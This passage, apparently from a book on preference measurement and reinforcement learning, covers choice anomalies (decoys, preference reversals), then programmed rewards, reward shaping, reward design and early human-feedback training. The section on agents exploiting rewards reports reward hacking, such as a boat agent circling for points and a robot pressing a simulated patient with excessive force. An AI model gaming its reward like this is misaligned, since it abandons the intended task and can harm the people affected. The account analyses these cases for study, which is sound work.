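1. She picks one feature, or aspect, at random. Aspects that matter more to her have a higher chance.
2. She discards every option that lacks it.
3. She repeats this with the remaining options until one is left.

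Suppose a commuter cares equally about convenience, which only the car offers, and clean air, which both buses offer. Half the time she thinks of convenience first and drives. The other half, she thinks of clean air first, eliminates the car, and picks between the buses by colour or at random, so she takes each bus a quarter of the time.

In this theory the weights belong to aspects, so an option no longer has a single utility that determines its chance of being chosen from any menu. The number of weights can also become unmanageable, because any group of options might share an aspect that the others lack, and ten options form 1,022 such groups. The researcher has to rule most of them out before looking at the data.

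Gul and colleagues offer a way to infer the aspects from choices. They treat two options as duplicates if exchanging one for the other never changes how often people choose anything else. In one of their examples, one airline flies to two equally attractive destinations, and its two rivals each fly to a different one of them. A traveller picks a destination, then picks at random among the airlines that go there. She chooses the larger airline three quarters of the time against either rival, and half the time when all three are available. Luce's rule would assign the airlines strengths of 3, 1 and 1 based on the same pairwise choices, and predict that she picks the larger airline from all three three fifths of the time. Identifying duplicates this way requires choices from many different menus, which few data sets contain.

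Similarity can distort even choices between two options. Barbara Mellers and her co-authors offered people pairs drawn from three gambles, each worth about 87 cents on average:

- A: a 29 percent chance of $3
- B: a 5 percent chance of $17.50
- C: a 9 percent chance of $9.70

People chose A over B 59 percent of the time and B over C 72 percent of the time. On a logit scale, A is then 0.36 above B and B is 0.94 above C, so people should choose A over C 79 percent of the time, but they did so only 51 percent of the time. Mellers and Karen Biagini explained that B and C have similar probabilities, so people comparing them concentrate on the prizes, and B's $17.50 looks far better than C's $9.70. Even Thurstone's full law, which allows a separate correlation for each pair, would require people to choose A over C at least 59 percent of the time.

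### Adding an option that nobody wants

The fixes for the red bus problem all deal with an added option that takes customers from the option most similar to it. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that an added option can instead increase a similar option's share. Suppose a shop sells a $2 paper towel with an absorbency of 4 and a $3 one with an absorbency of 6, and each gets half the sales. The shop then adds a $3.50 towel with the same absorbency as the $3 one. Almost nobody should buy the new towel, because the $3 towel is as good and costs less. But the comparison makes the $3 towel look like better value, and its share might rise from 50 to 57 percent. Researchers call this the attraction effect and the third towel a decoy.

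No random utility model can produce this result, whatever noise it assumes. In such a model, a shopper picks the $3 towel from all three only when its total utility is higher than both the $2 towel's and the decoy's. Whenever that happens, she would also have picked it from the original pair, so adding the decoy cannot raise the $3 towel's share.

Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, call this condition regularity. If a population violates it, some members must sometimes fail to maximise a utility that is independent of the menu. In the towel example, at least 7 percent of shoppers must have switched from the $2 towel to the $3 one because of a product they did not buy. Mixed logit cannot account for such violations because it approximates only random utility models.

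Later attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed success. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that it appears mainly when experimenters describe every attribute with a number, and usually not when people taste a drink or judge a hotel room from a photograph. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts, few of which produced a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is inferior and to have no strong prior preference between the other two options. The effect is therefore less of a concern for forecasts of everyday shopping than for choice surveys, which typically present unfamiliar products as tables of numbers.

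The compromise effect is another case where choices depend on the menu. Itamar Simonson found that people were roughly indifferent between two cameras when they saw only those two. When he offered a cheap basic camera, an expensive good one and one in between, people chose the middle camera more often than either of the others. Tversky and Simonson suggested that people weigh each option's disadvantages against the other options, and that a disadvantage twice as large counts more than twice as much. Under this account, the middle camera is favoured because it has only small disadvantages against the other two, while each extreme has a large one against the opposite extreme.

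However, this theory does not predict the red-bus pattern, and elimination by aspects does not predict the compromise effect. Explaining both patterns requires a more complicated theory than either of these.

Hess and colleagues still defend random utility for practical work. They argue that it can approximate many, but not all, of these patterns closely enough, and that forecasting what people choose does not require describing how they decide. A model in which one product's utility depends on its rivals may fit the data better, but the researcher loses the link to economic theory used to calculate how much a new train line or a lower fare would benefit people.

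### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A researcher can also leave the options alone and change the question. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had noticed that people attend mostly to the probabilities when they choose between gambles, but mostly to the amounts of money when they name a price. If so, it should be possible to construct two bets such that a person chooses one and puts a higher price on the other. They gave this pair of bets, among others, to gamblers in Las Vegas:

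| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 | 12 chips | 24 chips | 9 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 | 79 chips | 5 chips | 9 chips |

*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with pairs of bets. Each pair had a P bet, which offered a high chance of winning a small amount, and a $ bet, which offered a low chance of winning a larger amount. People first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately. Some named a selling price and others a buying price, and some played the bets for real while others earned an hourly wage. People who had chosen the P bet often priced the $ bet higher.

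In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino, with a professional dealer and a roulette wheel. Players used their own money and could set the value of a chip between 5 cents and $5. They chose one bet from each of ten favourable and ten unfavourable pairs, then priced all 40 bets using the selling-price procedure of Becker and his co-authors. In ten weeks, 44 people, including seven casino dealers, completed 53 games.

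For the favourable bets, players chose the P bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 percent) they put a higher price on the $ bet. When they chose the $ bet, they put a higher price on the P bet only 10 percent of the time.

The unfavourable bets rule out explaining the high prices by a bargaining habit or a preference for playing bets over selling them. Either motive would also have raised the prices of $ bets with a negative average value, but players priced these bets too low, apparently because they started from the large possible loss. When players had chosen an unfavourable $ bet, they put a higher value on the P bet 76 percent of the time. The data for this result are less complete, since Lichtenstein and Slovic had to exclude 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly because the player had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

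Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, although the experiment did not measure it directly because nobody answered the same question twice. With the favourable bets, players priced the $ bet higher 86 percent of the time but chose it only 53 percent of the time. If each player had one true ranking and slipped at random, players would have had to choose the wrong bet about 46 percent of the time to produce these figures, and they would change about half their choices if asked again. Rieskamp and colleagues report that in later experiments with bets of roughly equal average value, people changed about a quarter of their answers.

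### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

A person with such preferences can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she prefers the P bet to the $ bet but values the P bet at 8 chips and the $ bet at 15, and is willing to trade at those prices. The experimenter sells her the $ bet for 15 chips, exchanges it for the P bet, and buys that back for 8. She has lost 7 chips and holds neither bet, so the experimenter can repeat the cycle. Slovic recalls in *The Construction of Preference* that some people in the early studies kept to this pattern and could have been exploited this way.

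The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw how serious this was for their field, and in 1979 they published experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible objections, including that people behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment. The reversals persisted even though Grether and Plott paid participants to take the task seriously, let them express indifference, checked for bargaining habits and had economists conduct the sessions.

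Other economists made stronger attempts to eliminate the reversals. Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel raised the payoffs. Robert Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each person and increased the possible losses, which made reversals somewhat less frequent, but they remained common. Reversals also persisted when Marc Knez and Vernon Smith let people trade the bets with one another. In the 1990s Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, and later Grether and James Cox, eliminated them in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

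Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out why people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. If a person chose the P bet but asked $8 for it and $15 for the $ bet, the researchers had her choose between each bet and an amount of cash between the two prices, such as $12.

| Cash or the $ bet? | Cash or the P bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $ bet | cash | Her choices run in a circle |
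| cash | cash | She overpriced the $ bet |
| $ bet | P bet | She underpriced the P bet |
| cash | P bet | She did both |

Only 10 percent of the reversals came from circular choices. Nearly two thirds came from overpricing the $ bet, for example by asking $15 for a bet they would give up for $12. "Overpricing" means only that the price disagrees with the choice, and either could be closer to what the person wants.

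Slovic and his colleagues attribute the overpricing to compatibility. A price is an amount of money, so someone naming one starts with the money she could win and adjusts too little for the low chance of winning it. If that is right, reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money. The rate fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

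The explanation also predicts reversals in choices without gambles. When people chose between $1,600 in 18 months and $2,500 in five years, 74 percent took the earlier payment. When they named the immediate sum that each payment was worth to them, 75 percent put a higher value on the later one.

The form of the question also affects how people trade one attribute against another. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When people were asked to choose between them, 67 percent picked the more expensive programme. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. If the missing figure was the cost of the more expensive programme, for example, anyone who wrote less than its actual $55 million evidently thought it too expensive.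 The filled-in figures implied that only 4 percent of people would have chosen that programme. A planner who used the choices would put a much higher value on a life than one who used the filled-in figures.

### Constructed and discovered preferences

Slovic concludes that people often have no existing preference to report. On his account, a person who faces an important and unfamiliar decision, such as a career move or an operation, forms a preference while deciding. She may start from a prominent number and adjust it, or look for the reason that is easiest to defend, and the question influences which method she uses.

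On this view, a utility number depends on both the person and the procedure used to elicit it. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic applied this idea to environmental surveys. They wanted survey designers to work like architects, helping people build a considered judgement, rather than like archaeologists uncovering one that already exists. The designer would take people through each attribute and trade-off in turn before asking for an overall value. That value can be no better than the procedure, and the designer has a good deal of influence over it. The philosopher Douglas MacLean worried that doctors have the same influence when they help patients decide on treatment, because explaining the options also helps to form the patient's preference.

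Plott later defended a different interpretation, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences, but respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task and need practice, feedback and real incentives before their choices reflect what they want. The markets that eliminated preference reversals support this hypothesis. On this view, economists should estimate utility only from the later rounds of an experiment, and should distrust survey answers to unfamiliar questions asked only once.

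Consistency after practice is weaker evidence for Plott's view than it looks. A person who loses money whenever her price and her choice disagree will learn to make them agree, but she can do so by changing either one. To show that people have discovered a preference, an experimenter would have to start different groups with different questions and find that practice brings them to the same ranking. Even then, the result would apply best to decisions people make often, such as buying groceries, and less well to those they get little practice at, such as choosing a career.

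The two readings conflict less over familiar options. Someone who has drunk tea and coffee for years probably gives much the same answer however the question is asked. Slovic limits his claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

### Sen's objection

Both sides in this dispute assume that a considered choice would show what a person prefers. The economist Amartya Sen questioned this assumption in 1973, when he criticized Samuelson's idea of defining preference by choice. People also act out of duty, habit or loyalty, and may then choose something other than what they like best.

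Sen used the prisoner's dilemma to show that choices may not reveal preferences. Suppose two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Each wants the shortest sentence for herself, and confessing shortens her sentence whatever the other does. But if both follow a rule against betraying a partner, both stay silent and serve one year. An observer who reads preferences from choices would conclude that each prisoner, given her partner's silence, prefers a year in prison to going free.

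An economist can reply that loyalty is part of what she wants, and describe her options as "a year in prison with a clear conscience" and "freedom as a traitor". Her choices then fit a utility function again, and that function may predict her next choice very well. But it no longer measures how well off she is. A prison authority that used it to judge her welfare would treat her loyalty as evidence that she likes prison.

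## How reinforcement learning came to use programmed rewards

Decoy options, preference reversals and choices made out of loyalty can all mislead anyone who infers utility from choices. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly avoided these problems because they started with a numerical reward that someone had already supplied. They took this approach from two older fields, animal learning psychology and control engineering.

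### Animal learning and optimal control

In the 1890s Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes and put food outside. A cat scratched and pushed at things until it happened to open the door, and over repeated trials it got out faster. His law of effect, as he worded it in 1911, is that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change.

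Skinner later studied rats that pressed levers and pigeons that pecked at discs for food. A psychologist can observe when the food arrives and whether it makes a pigeon peck more often, without first working out how much the pigeon values it.

A machine can't be rewarded with food, so it needs some other signal to learn from. In 1948 Alan Turing described a machine with a "pleasure-pain system". When it had no instruction for a situation, it would pick an action at random and record it provisionally. A pain signal would erase the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a machine out of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads for the possible moves. Michie drew a bead to choose each of the machine's moves, and after the game he added beads to the boxes he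 had used or removed some, depending on the result. The rules of the game determined the result, so no one had to judge how well the machine had played.

Control engineers had their number from the start. In the 1950s they began to look for the best way to run a system over time, such as the flight path that uses the least fuel, and the cost was part of the problem they set themselves. Bellman's equation of 1957 describes the solution:

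V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

V(s) is the highest expected total reward possible from state s onwards. For each action a, the bracket adds the immediate reward r(s, a) to the discounted value of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities p. The backward calculation that gave 10, 8 and 6.2 for the cleaning robot's last three moves follows the same pattern.

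In 1960 Ronald Howard published a method for finding the best policy:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Calculate the value of every state under that policy.
3. In each state, switch to the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted future value.
4. Repeat until no switch helps.

Howard applied his method to deciding when to trade in a car. He supplied a table of prices, running costs and breakdown probabilities, and the method found the best age to sell. A driver who dreads breaking down at night could enter a higher cost for breakdowns, but the method doesn't help her work out how high that cost should be.

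Both fields therefore took the number as given and studied how to act on it. They had little contact until the 1980s, partly because control engineers usually assumed they knew all the probabilities, whereas an animal has to learn from experience. Watkins combined the two approaches in 1989. Lambert and colleagues point out that the control problems behind these methods had a clear definition of success, such as minimum energy use, which human preferences lack.

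### Keeping the reward outside the agent

In reinforcement learning, researchers count everything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes the motors and sensors of a robot the agent controls, as well as the program that computes the reward. If the agent could set its own reward, it could give itself a large number at every step without ever doing its task.

The boundary between an agent and its environment marks the limit of what the agent controls, and the agent may know about things beyond it. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still find the task hard, just as a person may understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

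Under this convention, whoever defines the task supplies the reward function, and the researcher who designs the learning algorithm takes it as given, like the rules of chess.

### Which preferences a reward can express

Leaving the reward to someone else is harmless only if that person can turn any goal into a reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis asserts that this is possible, and Bowling and colleagues worked out what it requires. With von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms alone, one can always construct a reward by paying the agent, at each step t, the amount by which that step raises the utility of its history h so far:

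r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but computing them may require remembering everything that has happened. A programmer usually wants a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, called a Markov reward. The theorem's fifth axiom, which concerns adding the same step to the start of two histories, ensures that such a reward exists.

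Some ordinary preferences break that axiom. Suppose a delivery robot must go down two corridors, and its owner doesn't mind which side it keeps to as long as it uses the same side in both. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and l₂ and r₂ the rewards in the second. The owner prefers left-left to left-right, so l₁ + l₂ must be greater than l₁ + r₂, and l₂ must therefore be greater than r₂. She also prefers right-right to right-left, so r₂ must be greater than l₂. No numbers satisfy both conditions. The programmer can fix this by including the side the robot used in the first corridor in its observations, so that the second reward can depend on it.

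A better memory does not help when a preference breaks the independence axiom. Suppose a hospital wants its robot to use the fastest delivery policy with a collision risk of at most 1 percent. It rejects a fast policy with a risk of 1.5 percent and chooses a slow one with no risk. But it would prefer a robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between the two policies over one that always uses the slow policy, since the overall risk is only 0.75 percent and deliveries are faster on average. No reward function with a fixed penalty for collisions can reproduce this. If the penalty is large enough to make the fast policy worse than the slow one, using the fast policy half the time is also worse than never using it.

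Bowling and colleagues connect the independence axiom with risk aversion and goals that combine several objectives. One alternative is to state limits on behaviour directly as constraints, an approach that Roy (2024) develops in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that constructs the reward function for preferences that satisfy all five axioms. To use it, a designer would have to compare gambles between histories, much as subjects in the early utility experiments compared bets. Designers have generally skipped these comparisons and written the rewards themselves.

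### Four programmed rewards

**Balancing a pole.** In 1968 Michie and Roger Chambers trained a program to balance a pole hinged to a cart on a short track. The program received a signal only when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track. Sutton, Andrew Barto and Charles Anderson returned to the task in 1983, with a reward of −1 for failure and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor of 0.95, a fall on step 11 contributes −0.60 to the total and a fall on step 101 only −0.006, so the total is higher the longer the agent keeps the pole up. Without discounting, every fall would contribute −1, and an agent that was sure to drop the pole eventually would have no reason to delay the fall.

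**Winning at backgammon.** In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network to play backgammon, a game with about 10²⁰ positions. The reward came only at the end, for winning. During play the network estimated the chance of winning from each position, and the program moved each estimate towards the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)].

If the estimate was 0.5 before a move and 0.8 after it, and the step size α is 0.1, the earlier estimate rises to 0.53. Over many games, the effect of a win spreads back from the last move to earlier moves. The program eventually played better than the best human players. Adding rewards for intermediate achievements can be dangerous in such games, because a chess agent that earns points for taking pieces might take them even when doing so loses the game.

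In 2013, researchers at DeepMind trained neural networks to play seven Atari games from screen images, using changes in the score as the reward. Scores are much larger in some games than in others, so the researchers counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. As a result, the agents could not distinguish a large gain from a small one.

**Walking.** A widely used reward for a simulated two-legged walker is

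r = v + 1 − 0.001 · Σ aᵢ²,

which the program computes at every step. The first term, v, is the forward speed in metres per second. The 1 is a bonus for staying upright, because the run ends when the walker falls. In the last term, aᵢ is the command to motor i, between −1 and 1, so the sum measures effort. Squaring the commands makes one motor at full power more expensive than two at half power.

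The formula has the same form as McFadden's weighted sum of attributes, and its weights also act as exchange rates. Staying upright for one step is worth as much as moving at one metre per second. With six motors at full power, the effort term is only −0.006, so the agent gains almost nothing by saving energy. A walker that stands still for 1,000 steps collects a total reward of about 1,000, while one that sprints at five metres per second and falls after 150 steps collects about 900. A programmer sets these exchange rates by hand, whereas McFadden estimated his from commuters' choices. The formula has no term for how the gait looks.

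### Luce's rule as a way of acting

Luce's choice rule entered reinforcement learning early, as a description of how the agent acts. Its role in theories of learning is older still. In the early 1950s Mosteller, who had measured the utility of money with poker dice, worked with Robert Bush on a theory in which each outcome directly changes the probability of a response. According to Perepelitsa (2019), in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, Luce argued in 1957 that experience changes the strength of each response and that the probabilities follow from the strengths. A typical model of this kind updates the strength U of the response that was just tried by

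new U = μ · old U + (1 − μ) · u,

where u is the effect of the latest outcome. If two responses both have a strength of 1, μ is 0.9 and the first response produces an effect of 3, its strength rises to 1.2. By Luce's rule, its probability then rises from 0.5 to 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55.

To connect learning with utility more closely, Suppes set out in *Behavioristic Foundations of Utility* to derive utility and subjective probability from stimulus, response and reinforcement alone. He presented parts of it in Paris in 1959, and he thanked Luce and Davidson for their conversations on the subject. So some of the same people measured utility and studied learning from reward, but reinforcement learning adopted only the rule for choosing actions.

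A reinforcement learning agent needs some randomness, because an agent that always takes the action that looks best may never discover a better one. The simplest solution is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a completely random one otherwise. As the textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* explains, this treats all the other actions alike, although some may be promising and others hopeless. Softmax action selection instead uses Luce's rule in its exponential form:

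P(a) = e^(Q(a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(b)/τ).

Q(a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a now. The temperature, τ, controls how random the agent's choices are. The table gives the probabilities for three actions with estimates of 5, 4 and 0.

| Rule | Q = 5 | Q = 4 | Q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action, with 10% random choices | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |
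| Softmax, τ = 10 | 0.398 | 0.360 | 0.242 |

The temperature has the same place in the formula as the size of the noise in a model of human choice, but researchers use the two models in opposite directions. A psychologist infers a person's utilities from how often they choose each option, whereas the agent already has its estimates and uses them to determine how often to take each action. The agent's randomness is there to collect information, and the programmer decides how random it should be.

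Luce seems to have been the first to propose this rule for choices, in 1959, although physicists had long used the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution. The engineer John Bridle named it softmax in 1990.

Some algorithms learn the exponents, called "preferences", directly, without estimating future reward. When an action earns more than the average so far, the algorithm raises that action's preference and lowers the others. For example, if an agent takes one of two equally likely actions and earns 3 more than average, a step size of 0.1 raises the preference for that action by 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and lowers the other by 0.15, so the probability of repeating the action becomes 0.57. Adding 1,000 to both preferences would not change the probabilities, because preferences, like utilities, have an arbitrary zero. Despite the name, these numbers contain no information about what any person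 prefers beyond what the programmer put into the reward.

### When agents exploit the reward

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To help it learn, they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles near the starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty for the rest of each lap.

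Suppose the cleaning robot's programmer makes the same mistake and adds 10 to the reward for every move that brings the robot closer to the dock. From three squares away, the direct route now earns 9 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 20 = 33.3. A robot that steps forwards and backwards forever earns 9, −1, 9, −1 and so on, which comes to about 42.6 after discounting, so it does better by never docking.

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players generally try to finish the course quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way round the course. It still scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average, without finishing the race.

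The bicycle and boat problems need different remedies. Randløv and Alstrøm had a sound goal but undermined it with a badly designed incentive, which they could correct. In the boat race, the researchers used the game's score as a substitute for winning, and the agent successfully maximised that score.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Skinner trained animals to do complicated things by rewarding successive approximations, which he called shaping. Programmers borrowed the word for extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to choose such rewards safely. The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

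F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back takes it away again.

The proof is short. Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the programmer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. In a run that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent's actions don't affect the starting state, so shaping changes the expected total of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

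If the cleaning robot's potential is minus its distance to the dock, the rewards on the direct route become 0.2, 0.1 and 11, for a discounted total of 9.2. The five-move detour now totals about 6.12. Both totals are exactly 3 higher than before, but the robot now gets useful information from its first move, because a step towards the dock earns 0.2 and a step away earns −1.6, whereas both earned −1 under the original reward.

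Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse, that any extra reward not based on a potential will make the agent prefer a worse policy for some environment and original reward. A programmer who knows the environment well may still be able to use other bonuses safely.

This is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, in which preferences determine the reward function up to a positive multiplier. Their theorem uses preferences between all possible histories, including histories that stop halfway at different distances from the dock. Shaping changes some of those preferences and preserves only the comparisons between policies that start from the same state and run to the end, which narrow down the reward function much less.

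Shaping would have kept the bicycle from going in circles, but it would not have helped with the CoastRunners boat race, because it preserves the best policy under the original reward. In that game, the best policy may well have been to stay in the lagoon.

### Reward design by trial and error

Many reinforcement learning researchers have never had to write a reward function because, as Roy notes, most studies report results on established benchmarks, which come with one. Designing one becomes a difficulty when someone applies reinforcement learning to a new problem. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) lists three desirable properties of a designed reward: it should leave the best policy unchanged, be interpretable to people, and give the agent enough information to learn quickly.

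In practice, designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and revise the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that this process is jokingly called "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Researchers now often have a language model write and revise the reward code. In one run the paper describes, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. After the same amount of training, the agent trained with the best reward function succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the agent trained with the worst never succeeded.

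The paper compares six automated methods and finds that further rounds of revision bring less and less improvement. It suggests this may be because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjust the weights. It also tests 30 variations in how the methods generate, test and select rewards, and finds that only four clearly help.

High scores did not guarantee sensible behaviour. For simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the paper's authors watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. This evidence is limited because there were only two raters, both of them authors, and they agreed less about naturalness than about whether the agent had completed its task. Better evidence comes from two simple hand-written programs that earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards or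 rocking in place, so the benchmark's reward itself allows such behaviour, whatever the training method. In another task, an agent scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Describing the task more carefully may not solve the problem either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway driving. For each task, they checked whether the model's reward ranked 500 courses of events in the same order as a known reward function. Even when the model was given an extremely detailed description of the known function, its reward often matched that function no better than one written without any description.

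Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got closer matches when they used language models only to choose what to measure, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of a lockdown, and then fitted the weights to comparisons between imagined outcomes. This resembles McFadden's method. However, the comparisons came from the known reward function or a language model, so the experiment does not test how well the approach works with people.

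## Why human judgements were not used as the reward

Good rewards are hard to write, so designers could have let a person watch the agent and reward it directly. Turing proposed this in 1950 in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", with a human teacher rewarding and punishing a "child machine" that would learn much like the pleasure-pain machine he had described in 1948. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

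The idea was therefore available from the start, yet reinforcement learning researchers rarely used it before 2017. Some gave reasons at the time. Later writers inferred other reasons from how the field developed, and these are harder to check because researchers seldom write down why they didn't try something.

### More rewards than people can give

Turing saw the main weakness of his proposal. He wrote that a teacher who can only reward and punish cannot convey more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. Suppose a pupil has to learn a 200-word poem by guessing, and the teacher answers only yes or no. If each word could be any of 1,024, the pupil needs ten answers to identify it, because each answer at best halves the number of possibilities. The whole poem takes 2,000 answers. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to communicate in other ways too, such as by giving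 orders in a symbolic language.

An agent that learns a video game needs far more feedback than that. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained each of their Atari agents for 50 million steps. The people who worked for them took three to five seconds to compare two short clips of play. If a person judged every step separately and took four seconds each time, one training run would require

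50,000,000 × 4 = 200,000,000 seconds,

or 6.3 years without a break. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost 28 years. At the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the judgements would cost about $400,000. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of computing for one run at about $25.

The four-second figure comes from a different task, and a person who watched the game live and occasionally pressed a button would work faster. The agents took about 15 steps per second of play, so 50 million steps would take roughly 926 hours, or 39 days, to watch without a break. The computer finished a run in about a day, so a person watching at normal speed would fall far behind.

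Christiano and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The arithmetic supports this claim, although they had an interest in making it because they were recommending their own method, which fits a model to a few thousand comparisons and uses that model to supply the rewards.

This reason doesn't apply to every task, however. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had people train a program to play Tetris, the game of fitting falling blocks into rows. Their instructions gave trainers about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the experiment (*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, 2009). Many of the problems researchers studied before deep learning were small enough for a patient person to supervise, but researchers still used programmed rewards for most of them.

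### Extending a few judgements to new situations

If a program can learn to predict a trainer's judgements from some of them, she does not have to judge every step. In a maze with 30 squares, the program can record her judgement of each move from each square. A Tetris board has 200 squares, each full or empty, which gives about 10⁶⁰ arrangements. She will hardly ever see the same crowded board twice, so a record of her past judgements is almost useless unless the program can identify similar boards.

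Knox and Stone dealt with this in TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). TAMER describes each possible move by features, measurements a programmer has selected in advance, and learns to predict the trainer's signal from them. In their experiments, the prediction was a weighted sum of the features, the same form McFadden had used for the utility of a freeway.

Suppose the features are the number of holes a move leaves and the number of rows it clears, and both weights start at zero. The agent makes a move that leaves two holes, and the trainer gives it −1. The model had predicted 0, so its error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on holes changes by 0.1 × (−1) × 2 and becomes −0.2. The model now predicts −0.2 for a move that leaves one hole and 0 for a move that leaves none, even on boards the trainer has never seen, so this one judgement changes the agent's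 behaviour on many boards.

This only works for things the features measure. If a trainer wanted the blocks sorted by colour, pressing the keys would not help, because the model in this example contains no information about colour.

Video games are harder still. In the Atari experiments, the model received four successive images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A weighted sum of pixels would be of little use because an enemy ship affects different pixels as it moves across the screen. Someone would have to write code to find the ships, then different code for the next game. A deep neural network, which has many layers of adjustable weights, can learn useful features from the images during training.

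Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that a model of the trainer should extend to situations she has not judged. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues compared their method with its closest predecessors, which they said relied on hand-coded features and simple tasks. The broader claim, that rewards based on human judgements had to wait for deep learning, is an inference from the dates. The dates fit it well, because neural networks learned to play Atari games from images in 2013, and a reward model that worked on such images followed four years later.

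But before deep learning, agents with programmed rewards also relied heavily on hand-coded features to estimate future reward, and research on these agents flourished. Hand-coding also made human reward unattractive because a programmer who had already written code to count holes and cleared rows in Tetris could guess the weights herself and do without a trainer.

### How people reward an agent

Researchers who did ask people for rewards found that they behaved quite differently from a program.

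In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let users of LambdaMOO, an online chat community, train a software agent called Cobot. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other, raising a topic, starting a word game, or keeping quiet. Users could type a command to reward or punish it, and gestures such as a hug or a spanking counted as weaker rewards or punishments. Because tastes differed, Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of whoever was in the room.

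In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. These came from 254 users, 218 of whom gave 20 or fewer. One user, who gave 594, loved roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for that user with a probability of 0.99. Another dedicated trainer preferred remarks about the social scene, and Cobot made them for that user with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for an agent choosing at random.

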